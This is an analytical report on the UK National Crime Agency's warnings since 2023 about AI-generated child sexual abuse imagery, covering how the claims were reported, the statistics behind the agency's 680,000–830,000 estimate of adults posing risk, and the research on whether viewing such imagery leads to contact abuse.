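# UK National Crime Agency warnings on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

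## What the NCA has said since 2023 and how it was reported

The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads the UK's law enforcement response to serious and organised crime, which in British policy includes child sexual abuse. It was set up in 2013 and had about 5,500 officers in 2023. Its Child Exploitation and Online Protection (CEOP) command handles child sexual abuse, takes reports from the public and runs an education programme. Each year the agency publishes a National Strategic Assessment of the main criminal threats to the country and also produces more detailed classified versions. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a charity, separate from the NCA, that finds, assesses and removes child sexual abuse imagery online.

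Since 2023 the NCA has warned about AI-generated abuse imagery in speeches, press releases and guidance. The term covers sexual images or videos of children made or altered with generative AI, whether or not they depict a real child. The best-known warning came on 17 July 2023, when Graeme Biggar, the agency's director general, said that AI would make real victims harder to identify and further normalise abuse. The agency's wording has changed considerably since then, and one claim now closely associated with the warning was first made by someone else.

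### The law

AI-generated abuse imagery was illegal in the UK before any of these warnings. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers non-photographic material such as drawings and cartoons. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) were already sorting AI images under these two Acts in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. Chris Farrimond, the NCA's director of threat leadership, promised in an IWF press release of 18 July 2023, *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF ‘sounds alarm’*, that officers would investigate people who make, share or view pseudo-images just as they would if the child were real.

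The Crime and Policing Act 2026 mainly added offences about tools. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (11 May 2026) lists a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce abuse imagery, which were previously lawful to hold. The Act also extends the ban on "paedophile manuals" to instructions for using AI. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) also reports a ban on "nudification" apps. Separately, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* sets out powers for ministers to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test whether models can produce the material.

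Parts of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect at Royal Assent on 29 April. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), gave 29 June 2026 as the Act's general starting date. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a briefing for youth justice lawyers, lists possession of an AI model for making child sexual abuse imagery among the offences due to start that day. If that timetable held, the possession offence has been in force since then.

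### The speech of 17 July 2023

Biggar launched that year's National Strategic Assessment with *The threat from Serious and Organised Crime in the UK* (Biggar, 2023), his first public speech in the post. The speech covered people smuggling, drugs, firearms, fraud, ransomware, money laundering and hostile states' use of criminals. Three sentences were about AI-generated abuse imagery, making up 71 of about 3,530 words (2%). They are in one paragraph on child abuse, between the estimate that 680,000 to 830,000 UK adults pose some degree of sexual risk to children and a complaint about technology companies rolling out end-to-end encryption. Biggar then described eight recent operations, of which one concerned a child abuse site on the dark web and none concerned AI imagery.

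In the first of the three sentences, Biggar said the agency had "begun to see" hyper-realistic images and videos "entirely created through Artificial Intelligence". He gave no number. Farrimond came closest to giving one the following day, when he said that AI-generated content was featuring in "a handful of cases" and that the risk was increasing.

In the second sentence, Biggar made two predictions, both with an unqualified "will". AI would make it harder "to identify real children who need protecting", and it would "further normalise abuse". He did not explain the first, but the phrase "entirely created" suggests the reasoning was probably that police would search for children who do not exist, and that pictures of real children would be harder to pick out as more generated ones circulated. The second extends a point about real material. Biggar had just said that the wide availability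 of abuse videos and images, and the groups that share and discuss them, had already "normalised such behaviours", and AI would add to the supply.

Biggar then made the boldest claim of the speech to explain why this matters. He said the agency assessed that viewing such images, "whether real or AI generated", materially raises the chance that an offender will go on to abuse a child in person. This is a claim that viewing the images causes a material increase in risk, and it treats wholly synthetic images the same as records of actual assaults. Biggar presented it as the agency's judgement and cited no study.

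Very little of this is in the document that Biggar was launching. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2023 for Serious and Organised Crime* (2023) covers January to December 2022 and never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence". The technology its child abuse chapter discusses most is "extended reality", an umbrella term for virtual and augmented reality. The closest it comes to AI imagery is a diagram that includes deepfakes, which the agency defined as digital manipulation of "existing real world imagery", whereas Biggar spoke of wholly generated pictures. The agency did write about normalisation, but it blamed the "widespread availability of online sexual content". Biggar's foreword makes a milder claim about viewing, saying that looking at indecent images of children "increases the risk of offenders escalating to contact abuse", without the word "materially"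 or any mention of AI.

The assessment also used probability terms tied to numerical ranges, whereas Biggar gave no such grade to his predictions about AI. For example, the agency judged it a "realistic possibility", meaning 40% to 50%, that extreme acts in virtual worlds could be an early pathway to further offending.

Timing explains much of the gap. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online forums, counted 25 sets of AI-created abuse images on one website in the last four months of 2022 and 68 in the first four months of 2023, so the problem was growing mostly after the period the assessment covered. Biggar therefore had good reason to update the audience. But whatever the classified versions contained, the published assessment contains no analysis to support the AI claims, and anyone who wants to check them has only the three sentences.

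### How the press reported the speech

Some news reports were entirely about those three sentences. The Guardian's *AI could worsen epidemic of child sexual abuse, warns UK crime agency* (2023) opened with the warning that AI "could further fuel an epidemic of child sexual abuse", and then the claim that one man in every 50 poses a risk to children. The text of the speech contains neither the word "epidemic" nor the figure for men.

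The report by the Press Association, the national news agency, which LBC ran as *Hostile states using organised crime gangs as proxies in the UK* (2023), led on Russia, North Korea and other states hiring British criminals. This had been Biggar's last point about the threat. Two passages much further down the report cover AI abuse imagery. One gives the claim about viewing accurately. The other describes hyper-realistic AI images as "difficult to identify as computer-generated", whereas Biggar had raised the related problem of identifying children.

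Other outlets mixed up the speech and the assessment, which made a few spoken lines look like a published intelligence finding. Children & Young People Now's *AI could increase incidents of child sexual abuse* attributed the AI concerns to the National Strategic Assessment and then listed augmented and virtual reality among "evolving AI threats", though the agency had not classed them that way. In the United States, Fox News attributed Biggar's sentence about viewing to "a recent report". It also reported him as saying that most child sexual abuse cases involve viewing explicit images, which he did not say in the speech.

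### Who first said that AI imagery wastes investigators' time

The claim about wasted time appears to have started with the IWF six weeks before Biggar's speech, which did not mention it. *UK's first line of defence against child abuse images faces AI threat* (Titcomb, 2023), published in the Daily Telegraph on 3 June, quoted Dan Sexton, the charity's chief technical officer. Sexton said that if AI imagery became indistinguishable from real imagery, "IWF analysts could waste precious time" trying to identify children who do not exist, to the detriment of real victims.

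A content moderation executive, whom Titcomb did not name, said that software used against abuse imagery can recognise images that have been reported before, but not freshly generated ones. These therefore look like new material and can raise a false alarm about a child in danger. In the article, an NCA spokesman said only that the agency constantly reviews the impact of new technologies. The National Police Chiefs' Council and the intelligence agency GCHQ were quicker to comment, both responding when the BBC published Crawford and Smith (2023), *Illegal trade in AI child sex abuse images exposed*, on 28 June.

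The NCA gave its own version of the concern on 18 July, in the same Internet Watch Foundation press release that carried Farrimond's remark about a handful of cases. Sexton repeated the line about precious time. Farrimond said there was "a very real possibility" that a larger volume of AI material "could greatly impact on law enforcement resources", and so lengthen the time it takes to identify real children in need of protection. Farrimond applied the concern to the police rather than the charity's analysts, kept it conditional and did not use the word "waste". Sexton's version was more quotable and shaped the coverage, as in STV News' *AI-generated child sex abuse images 'could distract from real victims'*.

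The Home Office was the third to make the claim, in September 2023, when the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, visited Washington. Scottish Legal News' *UK and US pledge to combat AI-generated images of child abuse* quotes her as saying that the imagery "obstructs law enforcement from finding real victims online". Braverman had dropped the condition and put the claim in the present tense. Police Professional's *UK and US pledge to combat rise in AI-generated images* is more cautious, saying that the images could slow police down, wording that the UK government used again that autumn. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also kept to "could" in October, writing in *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* that it feared a deluge of lifelike material could distract resources from detecting real abuse.

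By January 2024 the NCA had put its name to the stronger form of the warning as a member of the Virtual Global Taskforce, an alliance of police forces and agencies that also includes the FBI, Interpol and Europol. In the taskforce's *Technological Tipping Point Reached in Fight Against Child Sexual Abuse*, the members reported hearing that AI was already "extending the time and resources required by law enforcement" to prosecute offenders and safeguard children. *The fight against child sexual abuse*, a police science magazine article apparently from 2024, has the bluntest wording, describing the risk of "wasting law enforcement time trying to identify non-existent victims". The article features an interview with Wendy Hart, the NCA's deputy director for child sexual abuse, but the quoted words are the magazine's.

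The IWF raised the concern about wasted analysts' time, and Farrimond raised the possible strain on police a day after Biggar's speech. Within seven months, that possible strain was being reported as fact. None of these speakers gave a figure for police hours lost.

### From invented children to real ones

The 2023 speech centred on synthetic children, but the focus of later warnings gradually shifted to real ones. As early as October 2023, the IWF warned that survivors could be confronted with new AI images of themselves. The Virtual Global Taskforce's January 2024 statement covered both "completely synthetic imagery and those which include real children". The taskforce was also more cautious than Biggar about contact abuse, meaning abuse that involves physical contact with a child. Its members cited "a strong correlation" between viewing abuse material and seeking direct contact with children,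 which does not establish that the viewing is the cause.

The next assessments led with threats other than AI imagery. According to ASIS International's *UK Crime Agency Warns about Rise of Abusive and Manipulative Com Networks*, Biggar recalled the 2024 edition's warning that criminals were exploiting people's move to life online through cybercrime, fraud and child sexual abuse. The foreword to the NCA's *National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime 2025* notes that child sexual abuse continued to increase during 2024. The NCA led that assessment's launch with "Com networks", online groups made up mostly of teenage boys who compete or collaborate to cause harm.

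The agency addressed AI again in June 2025 with guidance for people who work with children, written jointly with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and sent to a network of 38,000 professionals. According to the IWF's *Professionals working with children given ‘vital guidance’* (2025), the two bodies told schools to give AI imagery "the same level of care, urgency and safeguarding response" as any other abuse material. They had in mind cases in which young people had used AI to create nude images of their peers, and in which children had reported "AI-edited" pictures of themselves to the IWF, often in connection with blackmail. A 2024 NCA survey helps to explain why the agency issued the guidance. Of the education practitioners who responded, 26% did not know that the material was illegal, and 53% named guidance as their most urgent need.

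Alex Murray, by then the agency's director of threat leadership, said on its behalf that AI tools "will increase the volume" of abuse material online and make it harder to identify and safeguard victims. Biggar had made the same point about identification two years earlier, but Murray now gave volume as a cause. Murray did not claim that viewing such material leads to contact abuse, but the safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, did in the same release.

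On 17 February 2026 the NCA and the police lead for child protection issued a joint warning, *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. It mentions AI image tools once, alongside encryption and a rise in reports of online abuse, as reasons why child protection was "now at a critical level". Trade coverage such as Jacques (2026), published under the same title, kept close to that text. The police leads also wrote that there is "a vulnerable child that has been exploited behind every image and every video". This is hard to reconcile with Biggar's reference to images "entirely created" by AI. One could argue that a synthetic picture exploits the children whose images trained the model, but Sexton, who made that argument in 2023, applied it only to some cases.

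A month later, on 17 March, Biggar (2026) mentioned the subject only briefly in *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026*: "AI adds complexity and volume, and algorithms accelerate and normalise harm." In 2023 he had expected AI imagery to normalise abuse, but he now attributed normalisation to algorithms. He presumably meant the systems that choose what people see online, since he said later in the speech that "the same algorithms" were radicalising teenagers. He did not repeat the claims about identifying real children or about viewing and contact abuse. Most of the speech concerned drugs, people smuggling, cyber-attacks and the case for a National Police Service.

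### The parents' campaign of July 2026

By 3 July 2026, the NCA's warnings had fully shifted to imagery of real children. That day, the NCA and the IWF launched a campaign for parents and carers, with adverts on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In its announcement, the NCA described offenders turning publicly available pictures of children into sexual material. It cited a gang that had used photographs from a UK school's website to make more than 100 sexual images of pupils, then tried to blackmail the school. Tim Wright of the NCA said that "even everyday family photos" were at risk.

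This is a different danger from the one in Biggar's speech. An altered photograph shows a real child, who may well be easy to identify, although the abuse in the picture never took place. That child is harmed whether or not viewers go on to commit contact abuse or police lose time.

Press reports made the advice sound stricter than it was. The Next Web's *UK parents warned against posting children’s photos publicly* (2026) began by stating that parents "should stop publicly posting images of their children online", and attributed this warning to the NCA. In its announcement, the agency asks parents to consider whether they are still comfortable with how others might use their child's images and whether they want to limit or withdraw consent, but it does not tell them to stop posting publicly. It also says that "it's ok to ask people not to post photos or videos". For parents who still want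 to share, it suggests using a "close friends" group or settings that restrict who can see the pictures. Wright's list of steps starts with checking privacy settings.

The Next Web's reading had some basis, since a parent who followed all of those suggestions would post very little in public. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, also wanted to open a debate on whether sharing imagery online should be the default. But Smith said in the same statement that the charity did not want to tell parents "don't share your children's images with the people you love and trust", and The Next Web reported near the end of its article that the aim was informed sharing with trusted people. In another headline from that day, parents were "warned over posting images of children", which is closer to what the two organisations had written. The IWF lists that headline on its website beneath the BBC Newsnight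 film *AI image generators giving rise to child sex abuse material* (Tidy, 2023).

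## How the NCA arrived at 680,000 to 830,000 adults

The estimate of 680,000 to 830,000 adults contains no information about AI, although Biggar moved directly from it to AI-generated imagery in his July 2023 speech. It is based on police data that end in September 2022, the month in which ActiveFence's count of AI-created images begins. The NCA's *CSA Scale Methodology 2023* (2023), a two-page annex to that year's National Strategic Assessment, explains the method and does not mention AI. The method is mark and recapture, which biologists have long used to count wild animals.

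### How mark and recapture works

Suppose a biologist wants to know how many fish live in a lake. The biologist nets 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A week later a second netting brings up 50 fish, of which 5 carry a mark. If one fish in ten has a mark, the 100 marked fish are probably about a tenth of the total, so the lake holds about 1,000. As a formula:

N = M × C / R

N is the unknown population size, M the number of marked fish, C the size of the second catch and R the number of marked fish in that catch. Here, N = 100 × 50 / 5 = 1,000.

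This works only if the net is equally likely to catch marked and unmarked fish, and if few fish arrive, leave or die between the two catches. The estimate will be too high if marked fish have learned to avoid nets, because too few of them will be caught again. It will be too low if the marked fish were slow swimmers, which are easier to catch both times.

### The NCA's calculation

The NCA compared two groups. The first was the adults on the UK sex offenders register for offences against children, who numbered about 75,000 on 31 March 2020. The second was adults whom proactive online investigations identified as committing child sexual abuse offences between 1 April 2020 and 30 September 2022. About one in ten people in the second group was already on the register. Dividing 75,000 by one tenth gives 750,000, close to the middle of the published range.

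The annex does not give the size of the online sample. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime 2021*, which first used the method, gave more detail. It included the exact number of registered offenders (74,656), their share of the online sample (10.9%) and the resulting estimate (684,917). Both estimates used the register as of 31 March 2020, so the central estimate rose between 2021 and 2023 because the agency had a longer run of online investigations, in which registered offenders made up a slightly smaller share.

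In one sentence of the 2023 annex, the National Crime Agency reverses the ratio its method needs. It reasons that if it is identifying about 10% of known offenders through online investigations, then known offenders must be about 10% of the total. The method needs the share of people identified online who were already known. The share of known offenders who were identified online was probably closer to 0.5%. The error does not affect the result, because the agency used the right ratio in its calculation. It had also explained the reasoning correctly in 2021.

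In the annex, the agency also overstates what it knows about the other nine in ten. It writes that they "had not previously been identified as posing a risk to children", but its data show only that they were not active registered offenders in March 2020. Police or social workers may have known some of them from an investigation that ended without a conviction.

### What the 95% range covers

The NCA describes 680,000 to 830,000 as a 95% confidence interval. If the agency repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, and all its assumptions held, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true number. The only source of error the interval allows for is chance variation in who ends up in the online sample.

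The width of the range gives a rough idea of the sample size that the agency left out. This is an inference, not an NCA figure:

- A total of 830,000 means that registered offenders make up 9% of the population (75,000 / 830,000), and a total of 680,000 means 11%. The agency's "one in ten" therefore has a margin of about one percentage point either way.
- The standard margin for a proportion p in a sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).
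- With p at 0.1 and the margin at 0.01, n = 0.09 × (1.96/0.01)², or roughly 3,500 people. About 350 of them would have been registered offenders.

The same calculation for 2021 gives about 650 people, which explains why that year's range was twice as wide. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't fix the more serious problem of an online sample that over- or under-represents registered offenders.

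### If registered offenders are easier or harder to find

For every registered offender in the online sample, there were nine people who were not on the register. If both groups are equally likely to turn up, there are nine times 75,000 unregistered people, or 675,000. If registered offenders are r times as likely to turn up, the unregistered group must be r times as large to produce the same nine, and the total becomes:

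N = 75,000 + 675,000r

| Chance of finding a registered offender, compared with an unregistered person | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Half as high (r = 0.5) | 412,500 |
| 10% lower (r = 0.9) | 682,500 |
| The same (r = 1) | 750,000 |
| 10% higher (r = 1.1) | 817,500 |
| Twice as high (r = 2) | 1,425,000 |

A difference of 10% in either direction moves the estimate almost to the edge of the published range, and the NCA offers no evidence that the real difference is that small.

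Registered offenders are probably harder to find online, which would make the NCA's figure too high. They live under police supervision, and many are on the register for abuse in person and may never have offended online. Most may also have stopped offending. *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (Karsna and Cain, 2026), a review for the Centre of expertise on child sexual abuse, cites research from Canada, the United States and England and Wales in which 5% to 15% of men convicted of a sexual offence committed another within five years. That range comes from official records, so it misses undetected offences.

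The National Crime Agency reported in 2021 that 8,740 of the 74,656 registered offenders had been in custody in December 2020. In its 2023 annex, the agency states that it excluded prisoners, but it still gives the number of registered offenders as 75,000. Subtracting 8,740 would leave about 66,000 and give an estimate of roughly 660,000, which is below the published range. The annex does not explain the discrepancy.

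Other factors may make the estimate too low. Everyone on the register has offended at least once, whereas the adults who pose "some degree" of risk presumably include many who rarely do anything an online investigation could detect. Police may also pay more attention to people they already know. In 2021 the agency said that monitoring and targeted investigations of registered offenders had not biased the online sample, but it did not repeat this assurance in the 2023 annex.

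Figures in the 2021 annex allow a rough test of the assumption. The agency excluded 63,679 "archived" offenders, whose time on the register had expired, and reported a figure of 3.2% for those it removed from the online sample. If that is their share of the sample, as seems likely, the same formula with archived offenders as the marked group gives a total of about 2 million, nearly three times the agency's result. That would mean active registered offenders were almost three times as likely as archived ones to turn up online. Age, death and giving up offending could explain much of that gap. But if two groups of convicted offenders differ this much, it is hard to assume that people with no record are exactly as easy to find as those on the register.

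The NCA defends its method by citing Bernard Silverman's 2014 work on the number of modern slavery victims in the UK, which used a related technique called multiple systems estimation. A statistician needs at least three overlapping lists to check whether being on one makes a person more likely to appear on another. The agency raised the possibility of adding further datasets in 2021, but its 2023 calculation still used two lists.

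### Who the estimate leaves out

The National Crime Agency acknowledges several other limits. The register includes both online and in-person offenders, but the online sample includes only online offenders, some of whom may also abuse children in person. The agency says this skews the final figure towards online offending. The estimate also leaves out archived offenders, offenders abroad who target children in the UK, and children who abuse other children. According to the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2025), 10- to 17-year-olds accounted for around half of the child sexual abuse crimes reported to police in 2024.

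The agency considers it "highly likely" (80% to 90% in its assessments) that more offenders are targeting or able to target children in the UK than it estimated, partly because the figure omits offenders who are overseas or under 18. That is a fair point about the overall threat, but it is no reason to think the number of UK adults is too low.

The agency writes that it cannot calculate the different levels of risk these adults pose, or assess how many of them are offending at any given time. The estimate covers everything from downloading images to contact abuse.

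### "Risk", "offenders" and "one in 50 men"

The 2023 annex defines the population as "UK-based adults who pose varying degrees of sexual risk to children". The 2021 definition began "UK based offenders". The change was sensible because the National Crime Agency cannot tell how many of the people in its estimate are still offending, but it did not use the new wording consistently. The main text of the 2023 assessment still called them "adult offenders", while Biggar's foreword called them "people". A February 2024 text on the public-sector news site Wired-Gov repeated "adult offenders".

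One question in Parliament omitted the qualification about risk. Christopher Chope's *Chris Seeks Evidence From NCA About Offences against Children* records that the Conservative MP asked in 2024 what evidence the NCA had for stating that "the number of child sex offenders" was between 550,000 and 800,000. He also misquoted the 2021 range, which ended at 850,000. The minister, Laura Farris, restored the qualification in her reply and referred Chope to the NCA's explanation of its method.

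The term "offenders" has some basis, because investigators had identified everyone in the online sample as committing an offence. But it wrongly implies that the NCA knows of several hundred thousand people who are abusing children now. "Paedophiles" would be a worse description, because it refers to a sexual interest in children who have not reached puberty, which the NCA did not measure. Karsna and Cain stress that such interest is different from abusive behaviour. They cite a survey of 997 men by Ó Ciardha and colleagues (2022) in which only three-fifths of those who admitted offending against children reported a sexual interest in them.

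The Guardian's "one in 50 men" is better supported. The NCA's percentages imply about 52 million UK adults, of whom about 26 million are men. In 2025 the NCA put males' share of child sexual abuse offences at 82%. If about 80% of the adults in the estimate are men, that makes 544,000 to 664,000 men, or 2.1% to 2.6% of UK men. One in 50 is 2%, so the headline slightly understates the result. The calculation assumes that people who come to police attention are typical of those who do not. The Guardian also kept the word "risk", which matters more than the rounding.

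### Earlier and later estimates

| National Strategic Assessment | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | At least 300,000 | Registered sex offenders, plus people identified from the most common dark web abuse sites |
| 2021 | 550,000 to 850,000 | Mark and recapture, with online investigations from April to September 2020 |
| 2023 | 680,000 to 830,000 | Mark and recapture, with online investigations from April 2020 to September 2022 |
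| 2024 | 710,000 to 840,000 | Mark and recapture |
| 2025 | 710,000 to 840,000 | Repeated from 2024 |
| 2026 | None in the overview or in the passages on harm to individuals and online harms | |

The apparent rise in these figures is steepest from 2020 to 2021, when the NCA changed its method. The 2020 figure was a minimum based on people who had already come to notice, whereas the 2021 figure was the agency's first attempt to include those who had not. The NCA warned against comparing the two. It called the new method "exploratory" and had "moderate confidence" in the result. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Staggering' scale of online threat to children revealed* (2021) repeated the warning about comparison, under a headline that used only the top of the range. The 2023 annex gives no confidence rating and does not describe the method as exploratory.

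The agency also says the 2023 estimate cannot be compared with earlier ones because results vary naturally between samples. That is a little too strict, since confidence intervals are partly meant for such comparisons, but a comparison would not show growth. The 2023 range falls entirely within the 2021 range. Both estimates use the register as it stood in March 2020, and the online investigations used for 2023 cover the same six months as those used for 2021, plus another two years. The 2024 range largely overlaps with the 2023 range.

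This makes one of Biggar's remarks hard to support. In a July 2023 speech, published on the agency's website as *Director General Graeme Biggar launches National Strategic Assessment*, Biggar called the figures "extraordinary" and attributed them partly to better understanding and partly to "a real increase caused by the radicalising effect of the internet". The estimate cannot show an increase, let alone its cause. The assessment Biggar was launching listed child sexual abuse under "No Change" for 2022 and described the threat as consistent with trends in 2021.

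Biggar gave no dates and may have had a longer period in mind. Some evidence suggests a long-term rise. Karsna and Cain report that in the 2024 Crime Survey for England and Wales, 13.1% of people aged 18 to 24 said that someone had sexually abused them in childhood, compared with 9.1% of all adults. But younger people may be more willing to report abuse, and the survey also counts abuse by other children.

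The NCA later reported that the threat increased in 2024, and its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) lists no change for 2025.

### What surveys suggest

The other main way to estimate how many adults abuse children is to ask them anonymously. Whitten and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 sources on self-reported abuse by adults in the general population, mostly in North America and Europe, and estimated that 1.5% of adults had committed contact abuse against a child under 13. Karsna and Cain, who review this research, applied that percentage to the adult population of England and Wales and got about 735,000 adults, which looks like independent support for the NCA's estimate.

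The two figures are similar by coincidence. The survey figure covers contact abuse of young children at any time in an adult's life, whereas the NCA's is weighted towards online offending and includes offences against children of any age. They also cover different areas, as the NCA's estimate is for the whole UK.

Other results from the same analysis give much higher totals. Whitten and colleagues estimated that 4.5% of adults had committed contact abuse against a child of any age and 6.5% had committed non-contact abuse, which would mean about 2.2 million and 3.2 million adults in England and Wales. The 4.5% may be too high because some of the underlying studies did not clearly separate abuse from consensual relationships between young adults and teenagers close to their own age. Whitten and colleagues also urged caution in applying their averages to whole populations.

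A German survey covered a mix of offences closer to the NCA's. Dombert and colleagues (2016) questioned 8,718 men aged 30 to 50, and 3.2% reported contact abuse of children aged 12 or under or using abuse material showing children of that age. This is higher than the 2.1% to 2.6% of men implied by the NCA's estimate, but the survey asked about past behaviour, while the NCA estimated present risk.

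Karsna and Cain think current knowledge probably understates how many people abuse children, and they conclude that researchers are still "some distance" from a reliable picture of the scale. They list the NCA's 2024 range alongside the surveys but do not test it.

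## Whether AI-generated imagery normalises abuse and leads to contact offending

Many of the adults in the NCA's estimate may only ever have viewed images. Biggar's remarks on AI-generated imagery were about how likely such people are to go further. They combine three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- Imagery, and the online groups that share it, make abuse seem acceptable to the people who use them. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before and after exposure and compare them with similar people who had not seen the material.
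- Viewing makes a person more likely to commit contact abuse. This calls for a comparison between viewers and non-viewers with the same sexual interests and the same access to children. Nobody could lawfully or ethically show abuse imagery to volunteers, so the best researchers can do is follow people for many years.
- AI-generated imagery does both of these things, as real imagery does. Showing this would take a group of people who had viewed only AI-generated imagery.

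Biggar introduced the claim about contact abuse with "we assess". In intelligence work, that phrase signals a judgement that analysts have reached by weighing case files, officers' experience, secret reporting and published research. The judgement may be right, but Biggar cited no study, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Whether viewing causes contact abuse or is only associated with it matters a great deal for a warning about AI, though it hardly matters to an officer deciding which suspect to visit first. If people who abuse children also tend to collect images, but viewing the images does not cause the abuse, a larger supply of AI-generated imagery would not create more contact offenders.

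### How many viewers have also committed contact abuse

*Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) is the source of the standard figures. It pooled earlier studies of people caught for online sexual offences, mostly involving abuse imagery. Across 21 samples with 4,464 offenders, 12% already had a contact sexual offence on record. In the six studies that asked offenders about their past, 55% of 523 people admitted one.

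Some samples produce even higher figures. The US Department of Justice's *Offender Psychology*, a paper on what drives people who offend against children, cites a prison treatment programme in which 85% of image offenders admitted contact offences that police had not detected. In another study, of offenders questioned straight after arrest, the figure was 57.5%. People in treatment or facing a polygraph may disclose more than others, and a few may confess to things they did not do, but official records clearly miss many contact offences.

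Even the 12% is high, since Karsna and Cain estimate that 1% to 2% of adult men are ever convicted of any sexual offence. Viewing abuse imagery and committing contact abuse are clearly correlated.

### Why the overlap does not show that viewing is the cause

Police do not arrest viewers at random. Officers may find images only because they searched a suspect's devices after a child reported abuse. Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation* that overstretched units may also concentrate on suspects with a criminal history.

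Arrest figures can greatly overstate how many viewers of abuse imagery have also abused a child if police are more likely to catch those who have. Suppose 10,000 men view abuse imagery and 500 of them have also abused a child. Police catch half of those 500 but only 2% of the other 9,500. They arrest 250 men who have abused a child and 190 who have not, so 57% of the arrested viewers are contact offenders, compared with 5% of all viewers. The figures would be the same even if viewing had caused none of the offences.

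The contact offence may also have come before the image offence. In *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant*, Babchishin, Lee and colleagues (2022) traced the records of 387 Canadian men with image offences for an average of 20 years after their first sexual crime. For 45 of the men, the first two sexual offences were one of each type, and the contact offence came first in 35 of those cases. Of the 255 men whose first recorded sexual offence involved images, only 10 (4%) had a contact offence next.

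These dates come from police files, however, and viewing often goes undetected for years, so some of the 35 may have been looking at images long before they abused anyone.

A third explanation is that something else, most obviously a sexual interest in children, leads people to do both. That interest is linked to image offending strongly enough for psychiatrists to count viewing as evidence when diagnosing paedophilic disorder, according to *Internet-Facilitated Sexual Offending*, a review from the SMART Office, the US agency that oversees sex offender registration. The US Department of Justice similarly says that the same urges drive viewing and contact abuse, and it regards people who view abuse imagery as dangerous for that reason. It says these urges nearly always emerge in adolescence, and it criticises "gateway theories" for mistaking a sequence of events for a cause. It is mainly criticising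 the idea that adult pornography leads people to abuse imagery, but the reasoning applies equally to the idea that abuse imagery leads people to contact abuse.

Sexual interest cannot be the whole explanation, though. Karsna and Cain describe a 2026 survey by Woodlock and colleagues of 4,918 men in Australia, the US and the UK, in which 5.5% reported a sexual interest in children but no sexual behaviour with them, 6.4% reported behaviour but no interest, and 4.6% reported both. The behaviour figures include some lawful relationships between teenagers. Even so, many men with the interest had not acted on it, so some other factor must separate them from those who had. Possible factors include viewing images, alcohol and access to children. Three of the ten Canadian men who went from images to contact offences had a drink-driving charge, compared with two of the 40 who committed a second image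 offence instead, but ten men are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What happens to viewers after arrest

Follow-up studies test Biggar's claim more directly because they track people who have viewed images. Seto and colleagues found that 2.0% committed a new contact sexual offence over follow-up periods of one and a half to six years. Baskurt and colleagues updated that work with 30 samples and 25,978 people. Official records showed a new contact offence for 1.5% over about five years.

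That average combines groups with very different rates. Among men with both image and contact offences in their past, 8.8% committed another contact offence, compared with 0.6% of men whose only sexual offences involved images. Babchishin and colleagues cite research in which 1% to 2% of men with non-sexual convictions committed a sexual offence within five years. On official records, men with only image offences therefore look no more likely to commit contact abuse than men with non-sexual convictions.

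Counting undetected abuse would raise the 0.6%, but even if police missed nine in ten contact offenders, the true figure would be below 6%. In two small German studies of people in voluntary treatment, 3.8% of participants in one and none in the other reported a new contact offence after about two and a half years.

The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that viewers usually progress to contact abuse, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The studies show how people behave after arrest, when they may lose contact with children, enter treatment, have their devices checked or simply take fright. Biggar's claim covers people who keep viewing without police intervention. The rate has also risen, from 0.7% in the 2011 data to 1.5% when calculated in the same way. Baskurt and colleagues attribute the rise partly to better detection, a police focus on riskier suspects and longer follow-up.

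### Anonymous surveys of people searching for abuse imagery

Protect Children, a Finnish charity, has tried to reach people the police have not caught. When someone searched for abuse imagery on certain dark web search engines, a link to an anonymous questionnaire appeared instead of results. *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,546 responses from 2021. Of the respondents, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing abuse imagery, and 10% said they did so weekly or nearly every time. More than half (58%) said they had at some point feared that viewing might lead them to sexual acts against a child or another person.

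These answers are alarming, and online contact can itself be a serious crime. However, it is not the same as contact abuse, and the survey had no question about what respondents wanted from it. The analysis also covers only 1.4% of the 108,330 people who opened the questionnaire. Most importantly, the question was only about what people did after viewing, so the answers cannot show whether the same people had approached children before they first saw abuse imagery, or would have done so anyway.

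The finding that best fits Biggar's claim is that frequent viewers were more likely to have sought contact with a child. Among daily viewers, 61% had done so, compared with 23% of occasional viewers, and frequency remained the best predictor after the researchers adjusted for other factors. We would expect this pattern if viewing raises the risk, but people with the strongest sexual interest in children would probably also view most often and seek contact most often.

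Asking viewers whether the material leads them to offend does not settle the question. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (Endrass et al., 2009) cites a survey of men who described themselves as attracted to boys, in which 84.5% said the material "rarely" or "never" increased their desire to commit sexual acts with minors. They had an obvious motive to say so, while people who feel guilty or want treatment may be inclined to blame the images.

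The University of Eastern Finland's *Use of child sexual abuse material is often associated with other forms* describes a more recent survey that received 2,384 anonymous responses from dark web users. Many respondents were still seeking abuse imagery and trying to contact children after earlier criminal charges. This is another reason not to treat low reconviction rates as proof that people have stopped.

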